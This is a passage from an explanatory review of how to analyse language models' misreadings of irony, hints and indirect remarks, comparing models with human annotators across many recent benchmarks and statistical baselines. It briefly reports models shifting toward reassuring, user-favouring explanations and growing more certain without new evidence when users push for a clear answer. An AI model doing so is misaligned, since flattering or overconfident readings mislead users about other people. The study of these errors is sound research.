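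By the sorting procedure above, only the microwave case is a clear misreading. The chatbot had offered a version without a microwave and the user was accepting the offer, but GPT-5.4 read this as a complaint. In the gym case, almost nothing in the transcript points to annoyance, and the user's request for a diet suggests that the nutrition advice was welcome. Most human readers would probably have made the same guess as the model. Claude's answer about interruptions is compatible with the user's note, because people can want both advice on a problem and a more personal plan. The motorcycle question is ambiguous, and GPT-5.4 chose a natural reading.

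Four hand-picked cases also can't show how common either pattern is.

Jin and colleagues point out that the notes have limits, because people who know they will have to explain themselves may form tidier intentions than usual, and nobody can report motives they are unaware of. But the notes do carry information, since seeing them improved models' predictions of the user's next message from 21.6 to 30.6 on a 100-point similarity scale. The researchers tested only notes that a model had rated as informative, so the gain from a typical note is probably smaller.

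### Values in long interviews

Experts also disagree, and a model can match their conclusions without reproducing their uncertainty. *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026) used 12 two-hour interviews with people in China about their hopes, worries and families. Six experts, including anthropologists and economists, picked the values that mattered most to each person, which the researchers grouped into ten broad types such as security and tradition. The three types with the most support became the reference answer. Agreement among the experts was only 0.389 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two raters.

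To estimate the best score they could reasonably expect, the researchers compared each expert with the combined judgement of the other five, which is fairer to the experts than the pairwise comparison in the empathy study. The experts averaged an F1 of 58.2 out of 100 for naming the right three values, and Qwen3, the best of four open-weight models, averaged 56.6. On a measure that also counts the order of the three, the experts scored 52.0 and Qwen3 scored 37.1. The size of that gap is uncertain because there were only 12 interviews, with large variation between them.

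Kostina and colleagues also tested whether the models' uncertainty matched the experts'. They ran each model on the task in eight ways, varying the instructions and whether the model received the interview whole or in parts. For each value, they compared how much the model's answers varied with how much the experts' did. The correlation was highest for Qwen3, at 0.46. DeepSeek's answers varied about as much overall as the experts' did, but often on different values. Llama's varied much less, so they stayed steady where experts disagreed. An analyst who sends only a model's unstable answers for a second opinion would therefore miss many of the cases that experts find hard.

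All four models also found security more often than the experts did. This counts as a shared error if the experts' judgements are taken as correct, but Kostina and colleagues leave open the possibility that the models noticed something the experts had overlooked. Agreement scores can't be used to test this, because they measure only how closely the models match the experts. Researchers could instead ask the models to cite the passages behind each judgement, then have experts assess those passages without knowing who had chosen them.

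### Keeping a 6–4 split

A woman arrives at work with a very short new haircut, and a colleague says, "You're brave." Asked whether this is a compliment or a dig, six of ten annotators choose compliment and four choose dig. Dataset creators usually store "compliment" as the reference answer and discard the four other answers.

Suppose three models each answer the question ten times. We can score their most common answer against the majority, or we can compare the full spread of answers using the distance

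distance = ½ × the sum of |human share − model share| over all answers

which is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

| Model | Compliment | Dig | Scored against the majority | Distance from the human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | Right | 0.4 |
| Q | 6 | 4 | Right | 0 |
| R | 4 | 6 | Wrong | 0.2 |

Only model R is wrong under majority scoring, yet its answers are closer to the human ones than model P's are. The majority is also unreliable, because ten people chosen at random from an evenly divided population would still produce a majority about three times in four.

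"Dig" is an equally good reading of this item, so it shouldn't count as an error. An answer that none of the ten people gave, such as that he is praising her courage in the face of danger, is probably an error. It still needs checking, because there is about a 6% chance that none of ten people would give a reading shared by a quarter of the population.

It also helps to know why the annotators split. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a person's label as the sum of four parts:

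label = true answer + difficulty of the item + the annotator's lasting tendencies + a passing slip

They also provide a version in which each annotator can have a different true answer, which suits a remark like this one better. Asking the same people again after a few weeks helps to separate slips from real disagreements. If one of the four withdraws "dig" and the other three explain why they stand by it, the split becomes 6 to 3 and the disagreement is real. If those three share a background, the split may reflect how different groups hear the remark. Researchers can check these things only if they store every annotator's answer separately, with an explanation and some information about the person.

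Splits like this are normal when people label emotions. GoEmotions is a collection of 58,011 Reddit comments, each labeled by three to five people using 28 categories. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that all annotators had chosen the same emotion for only 13.6% of the comments. They then collected 40 answers per comment from each of four small models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models' answers varied slightly more on comments that divided people, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.24. The correlations may be weak partly because three to five people give only a rough picture of how divided opinion is. Inoshita and colleagues also caution that variation between a model's runs is not the same as disagreement between people.

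The models' answers were closest to the human ones on comments where all the annotators agreed, but the gap was still substantial. Those comments are a good place to start, because a mismatch with a unanimous answer is more likely to be a misreading than a mismatch with a narrow majority.

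## Testing for readings that are too literal

After setting aside faulty items and equally good readings, analysts can classify the remaining misreadings. They can do part of this automatically with a multiple-choice test if each wrong option was written to represent one kind of mistake. Most research of this sort has looked for literal readings. For example, a host who hears "it's a bit warm in here" makes this mistake by reading out the temperature instead of recognizing a request to cool the room.

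### Writing the wrong options

On a holiday, Stefan and Kim are fighting in the back seat of the car. Their father says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." What did he want to convey? Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022) used this item in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*. It has four options, paraphrased here:

| Option | What choosing it suggests |
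|---|---|
| He has had enough of the arguing | The model understood the irony |
| He enjoys hearing his children fight | Literal: it took the words at face value |
| The air conditioning is keeping them cool | Word association: it linked "pleasant" to comfort in a car |
| He has remembered his wife's birthday | Irrelevant: the answer has nothing to do with the remark |

The car item has no option that gives a wrong implied meaning, which a model might choose if it detected a hint but misinterpreted it. Another item in the collection has one. Leslie asks Jane about the man she was with last night, and Jane replies that the latte is unbelievable because she doesn't want to talk about him. One distractor is that Jane thinks a coffee break is a bad time to discuss men, which treats her reply as a hint but gets its meaning wrong. The car item could have included a similar distractor, such as that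 the father wants the children to thank him for the trip.

A good literal distractor follows from the words but conflicts with the situation. An association distractor reuses a word or topic from the story without explaining why the person spoke. Some distractors fit both categories, so the test writer needs a rule for classifying them. In PILAPS, the English and Chinese test, Cao and colleagues had two types of distractor that reuse a word from the story. They classified those that attribute an intention to the speaker as wrong implied meanings and the rest as associations.

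Wrong options also have to be tempting. Hardly anyone will choose the wife's birthday, so in practice the item has only two wrong options. Arai and Ren (2026) avoid this problem in *DRInQ* by taking distractors from other situations where the same words would mean something else. In one item, a timid guest asks a host sitting beside an open, draughty window, "Don't you feel cold?" The guest wants the window closed. The distractors include readings that would be right in other situations, such as an offer to turn on the heater or a plain question about whether the host is cold.

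A test also needs some items where the literal reading is correct, because otherwise a model can do well by always avoiding that reading. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) includes a literal baseline for this purpose alongside its indirect replies. In one indirect reply, Betsy is asked how Alex's performance went and says "Alex sang a song", which implies that the performance was dull.

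### Comparing the literal share with chance

The basic measure is

literal share = wrong answers that chose a literal option / all wrong answers

*SocialReasonBench* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a test built on scenes from a video game, calculates this kind of share for each type of distractor. The formula does not account for how many options of each type were available, so the result needs a baseline.

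In the car item, one of the three wrong options is literal, so a model that picked among the wrong options at random would have a literal share of 33%. The metaphor items in the same collection have two literal options among four wrong ones, which raises the baseline to 50%. For a mixture of items, the expected share is the average of the baselines for the items that the model got wrong.

Suppose a model makes 12 errors on items like the one in the car, and 8 are literal. The expected number by chance is 4, and the probability of getting 8 or more by chance is about 2%. If the model makes only 3 errors and 2 are literal, the share is the same, but the probability of getting 2 or more by chance is 26%. These probabilities hold only if the errors are independent. Twelve errors that come from asking four questions in three wordings each are much weaker evidence.

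If a model's wrong answers are literal more often than chance, that is only weak evidence that it reads too literally, because a literal option is nearly always more tempting than a far-fetched one. People's errors on the same items are a better baseline, since the literal option tempts people too.

### The models of 2022

Hu, Floyd and colleagues applied this method to language models. They took their items from a psychology study by Sammy Floyd and others. The study had answers from 374 people and covered deceit, indirect requests, irony, evasive or otherwise indirect replies, metaphor, humour and whether two sentences form a coherent story. The models ranged from GPT-2 to text-davinci-002, an OpenAI GPT-3.5 model.

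The smallest models chose answers at random. Somewhat larger ones tended to choose the literal option, and the best usually chose the right one. When text-davinci-002 was wrong, it tended to choose the literal option over the other wrong ones. People did the same, though they chose the literal option less often. A literal error is therefore partly a good sign, because choosing the literal option requires understanding what the sentence literally says.

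The models did worst on humour, irony and indirect replies. On humour, text-davinci-002 chose the right punchline only 55% of the time, but when it was wrong, it tended to choose a slapstick ending, such as a shop attendant squirting whipped cream in a customer's face, over dull ones. It therefore had a partial sense of what a joke needs, which could not have been seen from accuracy alone.

Hu, Floyd and colleagues also tried removing the story and leaving only the remark. Accuracy fell most on irony, for both people and models, so the models were making some use of the story. But when the researchers shuffled the words in the story, the best models still did reasonably well on everything except metaphor, so some of their correct answers may have come from keywords.

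### English and Chinese in PILAPS

PILAPS, from November 2026, is the fullest recent application of the method. It has 1,886 items, half in English and half in Chinese. Each half contains 165 purpose-written items from the collection that Hu, Floyd and colleagues used, 60 items based on sitcom dialogue, and 718 short exchanges in which the model decides whether a reply means yes or no. Language models adapted the purpose-written items and the short exchanges into Chinese, and annotators checked and revised the results. The sitcom items come from *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese.

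The yes-or-no exchanges and the coherence items have no labelled distractors, so the error analysis uses 185 items per language, about a fifth of the test.

The eight models were Gemini-3.5-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, three Qwen3 models and three Llama models. Each model answered three wordings of every question. Cao and colleagues switched off or minimised built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so the results may understate how well those models do in ordinary use.

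Literal answers made up 79% of the English errors and 66% of the Chinese errors on the purpose-written items, averaged over six tasks. The chance figures below assume that all items in a task have the same mix of options as the published examples.

| Task | Literal share expected by chance | English errors | Chinese errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect requests | 33% | 95% | 87% |
| Irony | 33% | 94% | 85% |
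| Metaphor | 50% | 88% | 73% |
| Deceit | 33% | 76% | 61% |
| Indirect replies | 33% | 72% | 61% |
| Humour | 25% | 48% | 28% |

The tendency toward literal readings is very strong for indirect requests and irony, but for Chinese humour it is close to what guessing would produce. "Literal" also means something different for jokes. In one item, a woman says she made her husband a millionaire, and her friend asks what he was before. The right ending is "A multi-millionaire", and the option labelled literal is "A lonely guy". This answer is sensible but not funny, so a model that chooses it has missed the joke without taking anyone's words at face value.

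All eight models did worse on the sitcom items than on the purpose-written ones. Over the three tasks that appear in both forms (humour, irony and indirect replies), average accuracy fell from 65% to 50% in English and from 61% to 48% in Chinese. Ten native speakers of each language averaged 77% in English and 83% in Chinese on the sitcom items, so people could work out most of the answers. They did not answer the purpose-written items, so it is unclear how much less accurate people are on the sitcom items.

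The literal share also fell over the same three tasks, from about 71% to 52% in English and from 58% to 47% in Chinese. Models made more mistakes on dialogue, and the mistakes were more varied.

The native speakers also provide the better baseline. These are the literal shares of errors on sitcom dialogue:

| Task | Models, English | People, English | Models, Chinese | People, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
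| Humour | 38% | 21% | 30% | 12% |
| Irony | 54% | 45% | 76% | 15% |
| Indirect replies | 65% | 60% | 36% | 17% |

Literal readings made up a larger share of models' errors than of people's in every comparison, but the size of the gap varied greatly. For English irony and indirect replies, the gaps are so small that they could be noise, because people made only about 30 and 42 errors, respectively. English speakers who misread an indirect reply also usually took it literally.

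Models and people differ most on Chinese irony. The human figure of 15% is only 3 of 20 errors, and because those 20 came from ten people and 20 items, a few odd answers could change it a lot. However, a figure this low would be very unlikely if the true share were near 76%. Half of the human errors were word associations.

### Whose errors these are

The pooled figures provide little information about the best models, because the four smallest models, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, made more than two thirds of the 3,223 errors in the analysis. Gemini-3.5-Flash made only 65 errors and outscored the native speakers on five of the six sitcom tasks. On Chinese indirect replies, it scored 90% and they scored 91%.

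Gemini made too few errors to support much of a conclusion. Only 6 of its 375 answers on the English purpose-written items were wrong, but all six errors were literal, so it was the most literal model in the test by share of errors. Llama-3.2-3B made 158 errors, of which 69% were literal. A comparison of models should include both how often each gives a literal answer and what share of its errors are literal.

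On Chinese dialogue, literal answers made up about 17% of Gemini's 18 errors, close to the human figure. Of the 16 combinations of model and language on dialogue, this was the only one in which literal answers were not the largest group of errors. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the second most accurate model overall, literal answers made up 66% of 33 errors on Chinese dialogue. The tendency isn't confined to small models, but there is little evidence that it persists in the best ones.

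### Two prompts with opposite effects

Cao and colleagues also tried prompts that asked the model to write out some reasoning before answering. One set asked it to think step by step, which researchers call chain-of-thought prompting. Another asked what the speaker was thinking, feeling or intending, which they call theory-of-mind prompting.

| Items | Ordinary prompt | Step by step | Speaker's mind |
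|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-written, English | 79% | 80% | 73% |
| Purpose-written, Chinese | 66% | 67% | 60% |
| Sitcom dialogue, English | 52% | 55% | 51% |
| Sitcom dialogue, Chinese | 47% | 51% | 46% |

Step-by-step reasoning raised the share of literal readings in all four comparisons, and thinking about the speaker lowered it. Several of these changes are small and are notable only because their direction is consistent.

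When the literal share falls, some of the lost literal answers may have become other errors instead of correct answers. On the English purpose-written items, a rough calculation from the averages suggests that the theory-of-mind prompts cut literal errors from about 21% of all answers to 17%, while other errors rose from a little under 6% to a little over 6%. Most of the change was an improvement, but some models seem to have replaced literal answers with other wrong ones.

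The best of the three theory-of-mind prompts asked what the speaker meant beyond the literal meaning. That is close to an instruction to avoid the literal option. In a test where the literal option is always wrong, avoiding it raises the score whether or not the model has understood the speaker. Improvement after a prompt change is therefore only preliminary evidence about the cause of an error.

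### Indic languages in VakyArth

*VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, September 2026), the first test of this kind for Indic languages, tests for overly literal readings in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Native speakers wrote the 578 items and deliberately included literal readings among the wrong answers to the multiple-choice questions. The five models tested had between 8 and 111 billion parameters, and none was among the strongest of the year.

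On multiple-choice items where one wrong option was clearly the literal reading, 59.1% of the wrong answers were literal, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. This is good evidence of a tendency toward literal readings, though Singh and colleagues compare the rate only with chance, not with people's errors.

Their examples suggest that models often lack the relevant cultural knowledge. In one Tamil item, a mother tells departing guests to wet their hands and go. By convention, this invites them to stay and eat. All five models got it wrong, but only two chose the literal option, that she was telling them to wash their hands. The other three chose the option that she was telling them to go home and eat. Those three seem to have connected the phrase with food but missed the invitation.

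A person who had never heard the phrase might well make either mistake. Knowing that speakers often mean more than they say would not help much, because nothing in the words points to an invitation. In a Punjabi example, by contrast, someone arrives late and an aunt remarks that the VIP has come and the programme can start. All five models took this as a warm welcome, although the lateness is a clue that needs no special knowledge of Punjabi.

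VakyArth also has a harder task that gives the model no interpretations to choose from. The model reads a text and a statement about it, then decides whether the statement follows from the text, contradicts it or does neither. All four models in this part of the analysis failed the same 24.7% of items, and the same 41.7% of those on social conventions. Models that fail more than half the items are bound to fail some of the same ones, so it takes a further calculation to measure how far the overlap exceeds chance.

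When the right answer was "contradicts", the models answered "follows" 53.8% of the time. Singh and colleagues interpret this as a preference for the literal meaning. That interpretation often fits, as when a father says he has told his son something 100 times and a model accepts that he has said it exactly 99 times before. But in another item, an aunt tells a young relative that they look thin, and the statement to judge is that she was mocking their health. In Punjabi culture the remark expresses concern, so the reference answer is "contradicts". A model that answers "follows" is over-reading the remark, not taking it literally. Four of the five models answered "left open", which is also hard to call a literal reading.

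Items that every model fails may also have wrong reference answers. The team had only one native speaker per language, so no second native speaker on the team could confirm a doubtful answer. For example, "left open" is a defensible answer about the aunt if the reader knows only her words. Analysts should have several more speakers of the language answer such items before treating them as the hardest cases.

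### What multiple choice cannot show

A multiple-choice test can record only the mistakes that its author thought of. *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning* (Eo and Lim, 2026) tests models on replies made without words. In one item, someone is told to write ten pages of a report every day and points to a broken laptop. Besides literal and mistaken readings, the options include a vague description of the exchange, in which one person is asking a question and the other responds only with an action. Such descriptions accounted for more than half of the errors by GPT-4o and two open models, all from 2024. Without that option, the models would have had to choose another, and a reader might have concluded that most of their errors were literal readings or that most were mistaken ones. The share of errors that are literal therefore can't be compared directly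 between tests with different options.

Offering a literal option does not guarantee that models will choose it, either. DRInQ's items include the plain-question reading, yet the errors that Arai and Ren describe are mostly cases of reading too much into the question.

A literal answer also doesn't show whether the model failed to detect the irony, hadn't learned an idiom, or picked the option that shares the most words with the remark. Cao and colleagues consider word overlap a likely factor. A test author can reduce the overlap by rewording the literal option, for instance from "he enjoys hearing his children fight" to "the noise in the back doesn't bother him". If the model then picks the literal option much less often, the original wording caused some of its literal answers.

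Finally, a multiple-choice test always lists the right reading. In VakyArth, every model did better on multiple choice than on the task without options, in all four languages. The two tasks use different questions, so the gap doesn't precisely measure how much the options help. A more direct check is to ask a sample of the questions without options first and then show the list. If a model answers that the father is enjoying the drive and then picks the ironic reading from the list, its multiple-choice score overstates how well it would understand him in conversation.

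## Testing for readings that go too far

A model that interprets every remark as a hint can score well on a test in which every remark is a hint. It may choose the wrong hidden meaning, but the test cannot reveal whether it would also find hidden meanings where there are none. Most tests of hints, irony and indirect replies have this design, which is partly why the wrong answers on them are mostly literal readings.

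### Items with nothing to find

To detect over-reading, a test also needs items where the speaker means only what they say, and items where the evidence doesn't show whether they mean more. The simplest way to write them is to keep the remark and change the situation. In each version below, a guest tells her host "it's a bit warm in here".

| Situation | Right answer |
|---|---|
| She fans herself and glances at the closed window behind the host | She wants the window open |
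| The host is setting a new thermostat and has asked her how the room feels | She is reporting the temperature |
| She says it as she sits down, and the story adds nothing else | She may be hinting or just making conversation |

When a control reuses the test item's wording, a model can't succeed by recognising a stock phrase. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* instead changes the reply in its literal baseline. Asked about Alex's performance, Betsy says that Alex performed really well, which answers the question directly. This control is usable but easy, because a model can tell the reply from the indirect one, "Alex sang a song", by its wording alone.

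The wording of the question also matters, because "What does she want?" implies that she wants something. "What, if anything, is she suggesting?" leaves open whether she is suggesting anything. All three versions also need the same answer options, including "nothing beyond what she said" and "the story doesn't settle it". If that last option appears only on the open items, the model can use it to identify them.

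Test writers need evidence that an item is open, and the best evidence is that careful readers disagree about it. In *CEI*, Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026) had three trained annotators label 300 scenarios involving remarks such as sarcasm, passive aggression and deflection. Agreement was low, with kappa ranging from 0.06 to 0.25 depending on the type of remark, and they attribute this to remarks having several valid readings. Vague categories or hurried work could also produce agreement that low, so annotators should explain their answers before anyone classes an item as open.

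Suppose a test has 40 items with a hidden meaning, 40 with none and 20 open items, where the right answer is that the story doesn't settle which meaning is intended. On an open item, choosing the plain meaning counts as a missed meaning, and choosing the hidden one counts as an over-reading. For simplicity, neither model below ever picks the wrong hidden meaning.

| Items | Model | Correct | Missed meanings | Over-readings |
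|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden meaning (40) | S | 38 | 2 | – |
| | T | 22 | 18 | – |
| Nothing implied (40) | S | 20 | – | 20 |
| | T | 36 | – | 4 |
| Open (20) | S | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| | T | 6 | 12 | 2 |

Both models get 64 of the 100 items right. Most tests contain only items with a hidden meaning, and on those S scores 95% and T scores 55%. S also finds a hidden meaning in half of the remarks that have none, while T does so in a tenth.

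Suppose we prompt T to look for hints, and its answers become the same as S's. It now gets 16 more items with a hidden meaning right and 16 more items without one wrong, so it finds hints more often but is no better at distinguishing when there is one. On a test containing only hints, the prompt would appear to improve accuracy by 40 points.

### Body language

*Mind the Motions* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tests how models interpret body language and includes some cues that reveal no state of mind. The researchers picked out gestures, postures, pauses and other cues in four-second clips from sitcoms, films and reality shows, which gave them 1,022 items. Annotators used a published dictionary of 407 cues to choose the meaning that best fitted each scene. They marked a cue "invalid" if it was noticeable but pointed to no state of mind, and a second annotator checked the labels. The models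 received the clip with up to a minute of dialogue and chose among four explanations of the cue.

| Respondent | Cues with a meaning | Invalid cues |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology experts | 76.3% | 86.3% |
| Non-experts | 63.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.2% | 63.5% |
| o1 | 64.9% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4o | 64.9% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 65.5% | 30.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 66.0% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 57.3% | 0.0% |

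Most of the models did as well as the non-experts on cues that had a meaning, but only Gemini came close on invalid cues, which had none. The smallest Qwen model never identified an invalid cue as meaningless, although random guessing would have scored 25%. In one published error, o1 interpreted someone sitting forward as intending to show empathy.

Lee and colleagues report that over-readings far outnumbered missed meanings, even though the test offered many more chances to miss a meaning. Judging from the scores, only about one cue in six was invalid. For every 100 cues, o1 made about 8 over-readings and about 29 errors on cues that did have a meaning. Since missed meanings were much rarer than over-readings, most of those 29 must have been cases where o1 recognized that the cue meant something but chose the wrong meaning. This was its most common error, and a table that counted only missed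 meanings and over-readings would omit it.

Non-experts scored 69.3% overall and o1 scored 62.5%, but the non-experts judged a sample of 50 items in which at least half the cues seem to have been invalid. With the same mix of valid and invalid cues as the models had, they would have scored about 65%. Nearly all of their advantage therefore comes from the items with invalid cues, and they judged only about 30 of those.

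The label "invalid" is also a judgement that depends on one dictionary and on annotators who found no meaning in the scene. But a person sitting forward, for example, may well be showing interest. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

Lee and colleagues also tested four published methods for improving theory of mind on two of the Qwen models. A method based on taking the character's perspective raised accuracy on invalid cues from about 30% to 40% in both models. The other three lowered it, in one case to 3.3%, so prompting a model to think about minds can evidently make it read too much into them.

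### Explaining a friend's behaviour

People often ask chatbots to explain someone else's behavior, and in many cases only that person knows the answer. Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) wrote 604 short accounts of such cases for *Reading Too Much Into It?*. In one, Alex hands the narrator two concert tickets, suggests going together on Saturday, smiles briefly and goes back to his phone.

To build the accounts, the researchers paired everyday activities from an American time-use survey with social behaviours from two collections of dialogue. Two models each wrote an account for all 705 pairs, with instructions to make the behaviour naturally open to both a friendly or harmless reading and an unfriendly one. A third model chose the better account or rejected both, which removed 101 pairs. Two psychologists who had helped write the criteria made the same choice for 50 pairs. Their agreement,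 measured by kappa, was 0.79 with each other and 0.70 with the model.

Eight open-weight models, none among the strongest of 2026, then explained each account over four turns. The user first asked for a list of plausible explanations, then twice asked what the model thought, and finally said they needed a clear answer. The facts never changed. In some versions, the user began by mentioning symptoms of depression or social anxiety.

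In the opening lists, about half of the explanations were neutral, 30% were negative and 18% were positive. But more of them were favourable to the narrator (18%) than unfavourable (10%). "She felt overwhelmed", for instance, is negative but implies nothing about the narrator. By the last turn, 37% were favourable to the narrator and 6% unfavourable. For users who had mentioned social anxiety, the figures were 45% and 3%.

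The models therefore leaned towards reassurance. This isn't necessarily over-reading, because the two readings of an account didn't have to be equally likely. But every account had passed a check that an unfriendly reading fitted it naturally, and by the end the models rarely mentioned an unfriendly reading.

A model also labelled how firmly each explanation was put, and it agreed well with the psychologists on a sample of responses (kappa of 0.82 across the labels). The opening request for a list invites tentative wording, so the fairest comparison is between the first request for an opinion and the last. These are averages for users who mentioned no symptoms:

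| How the model put the explanation | First request for an opinion | Request for a clear answer |
|---|---|---|
| As one possibility | 53.6% | 60.7% |
| As the likely or preferred one | 44.6% | 34.2% |
| With high certainty | 1.9% | 4.9% |

Fong and colleagues conclude that commitment can strengthen without new evidence. High certainty rose mostly in two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (from 6.5% to 18.3%) and Nemotron-3-Super (from 3.2% to 14.4%). In the other six it stayed below 3%, and the share of explanations that the models favoured at all fell. A control supports the conclusion better. When the user asked for a clear answer straight away, the models sounded less certain than when the same request came at the end of a conversation.

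The study's psychologists checked accounts and labels, but nobody asked people to explain Alex's behaviour, so we can't tell whether a friend would have been more cautious or less reassuring.

### Interpretive closure

In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) call a response "interpretive closure" when it turns an unsettled situation into a more definite account of what is happening, what someone meant or what the user should do. They wrote 24 prompts about early romance, teachers and students, workplaces and friendships. In half of them the user is the person affected, and in the other half the user describes somebody else's situation. GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash each answered every prompt once in March 2025.

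The first author coded the 72 responses for three patterns, which could overlap:

| Pattern | What the response does | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative closure | Settles on a single account of what happened or what was meant | 29 (40%) |
| Normative advice under uncertainty | Recommends an action that presupposes one reading | 63 (87.5%) |
| False epistemic signalling | Uses words like "maybe" but still builds on one favoured reading | 63 (87.5%) |

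Yuan and colleagues report that 9 of the 72 responses (12.5%) preserved the uncertainty, but their own counts imply that at most 3 did. All 24 of Gemini's responses and 23 of GPT-4o's contained advice of this kind, and 22 of Claude's showed false signalling, so at least 69 responses had one of the patterns.

Narrative closure took two forms. In 20 responses the model developed the user's own suspicion or hope, and in 9 it offered a different account instead. For example, when a student worried that a teacher didn't think highly of them, Claude answered that they were "probably reading too much into it" and explained what might really be going on. Such a reply can also go too far if the model has no more evidence than the user.

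The form of the error varied with the story's perspective. Models went along with the user's account in 13 of 36 first-person cases and 7 of 36 third-person cases, and replaced it in 3 first-person cases and 6 third-person cases. The difference was largest in stories about teachers and students, where models sided with the first-person account in 4 of 9 cases and with the third-person account in none. With so few responses, these differences are only suggestive. If they are real, a student who asks about their own teacher is more likely to have a suspicion confirmed than a friend who asks on the student's behalf.

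The 87.5% figure for advice looks too high as a measure of over-reading. In one example, a friend hasn't repaid a debt, and Gemini recommends a direct but gentle conversation. Yuan and colleagues say this treats the debt as an awkward oversight, but the advice works equally well if the friend is avoiding payment, and the user would find out which it is by having the conversation. Narrative closure is closer to what most people would call reading too much into things. The study used only one coder, so we don't know how often a second would have agreed, and it again didn't compare the model's responses with the advice people give.

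Yuan and colleagues found closure nearly everywhere, while Fong and colleagues found high certainty in about 5% of explanations. Much of the difference comes from how they classify a hedged preference for one reading. Fong and colleagues class "She was probably distracted" as a likely reading, but Yuan and colleagues could count it as false signalling if the rest of the response depended on it. An analyst has to decide whether to count such a hedged preference as an error.

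### When to commit

An exchange in *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) shows why the decision is hard. The benchmark has 236 open questions written by experts in language, literature and philosophy. In the exchange, A says there is a lot of backstory and B replies, "Drop the lore man." B could be asking A to share the backstory or to leave it out, and the reference answer requires both readings. DeepSeek R1 answered that B was impatient and didn't want to hear it. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered that B was being friendly and wanted to hear everything. Foster and colleagues say that models often gave only one reading, though they don't count how often.

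Gemini considered the other meaning of "drop" before rejecting it. Its reading of "drop" as "share" is defensible, because people do talk of "dropping" an album or a link. The moods it attributed to B are harder to defend, because nothing in one short line shows that B was impatient or friendly.

The best argument for committing to one reading is that all implied meaning rests on ordinary assumptions. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to interpret implied meaning, acknowledges that extra background could sometimes justify a different reading, even of standard examples. Grice's driver, who needs petrol, could not act on the passer-by's remark about a garage if he first had to rule out that it was a joke. Somebody who asks what a remark meant usually wants an opinion, and a list of eight possibilities doesn't give them one. Caution can also lower a model's score, as it did when GPT-4 would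 not commit to an answer about tactless remarks.

When a user asks a model to explain a friend's silence, the model has only that user's account, and its answer may depend on who is telling the story. The user may then stop looking for other explanations, or act on the one the model gave. Yuan and colleagues make this argument well, but they studied only the models' responses, so the effect on users is still a conjecture.

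Both arguments are right about some cases, and the cost of each mistake helps to separate them. If p is the probability that a hint was intended, acting on it is the better bet when

p > cost of over-reading / (cost of over-reading + cost of missing the hint)

Opening a window for a guest who was only chatting does very little harm. If leaving her too warm would be three times as bad, the host should act whenever the chance that she was hinting is above 25%. Accusing a friend of dodging a debt that he has forgotten might be nine times as bad as waiting another week, so the user should be more than 90% sure that he is dodging it. If asking would do little harm, it is often better than acting or waiting.

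That rule is about what to do, which is separate from how much confidence to express. A response can suggest opening the window and still mention that she may just have been chatting. For error analysis, it is reasonable to accept a likely reading when the response presents it as likely. The reading should count as an error if the response states it as fact, adds feelings or motives without evidence, or leaves out an alternative that would change what the user should do. Foster and colleagues recommend listing the competing readings in the reference answer, which lets a scorer check for omissions.

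Scorers also need to check that the details in an explanation come from the item. In another LALA question, Jane is writing down a gardener's number that Rob gave her and asks where he got it. Rob, who is wearing a bright blue shirt, says he picked it up in a vintage shop. The joke is that "number" can also mean an eye-catching piece of clothing. GPT-OSS 120B explained it with a vinyl record and a song about a gardener, neither of which is in the story. Of the two model judges, Qwen3 14B gave this explanation full marks and GPT-5.6 Sol gave it none.

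### Too literal and too imaginative

These results are compatible with the evidence that models are too literal, because a model can have both faults and each study design brings out one of them. Cao and colleagues found mostly literal errors, but they used items where the literal option was always wrong. The studies of over-reading mostly ask what lies behind a person's behaviour, which encourages the model to find a hidden meaning.

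*Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026) had models interpret a remark with the help of a picture, and found both kinds of error in the same test. Models sometimes read a complicated hint into a simple remark, and sometimes took a real hint literally. Errors became more common as the wording gave weaker clues and the meaning depended more on the social situation in the picture.

Training can also reduce missed meanings without reducing unsupported inferences. *PragReST* taught small open models to compare what a speaker said with what they could have said instead. On one test of implied meaning, errors tagged as missed intentions fell from 40 to 22 and overly literal readings from 30 to 15, but unsupported inferences did not fall. Comparing a remark with its alternatives helps a model detect that "Alex sang a song" is an oddly uninformative answer, but it doesn't help the model check whether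 the situation supports its explanation.

Thinking for longer doesn't always help either. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that it makes reasoning models take "some" and "or" literally, so that they no longer infer from "some of the guests have left" that others are still there. A literal reply doesn't always mean that the model failed to detect the hint. In *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), researchers could tell from the internal activity of six models whether the sender of a message wanted recognition or an evaluation, but three of the six still failed to act on it in their replies.

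## Sorting the errors and checking the categories

Free-text answers have no distractors that define the types of mistake in advance, so somebody has to read the wrong answers and work out what kinds of error they contain. The result depends on which answers they read and how they sort them.

### How many errors to read

Analysts seldom have time to read every error, so they should read a random sample rather than the first 50 errors in a file, which may all come from the same few items.

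Suppose an analyst reads 100 of a model's errors and 20 of them are over-readings. The 95% interval for the share among all the model's errors then runs from about 13% to 29%. These limits come from Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual textbook formula when samples or shares are small:

limits = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

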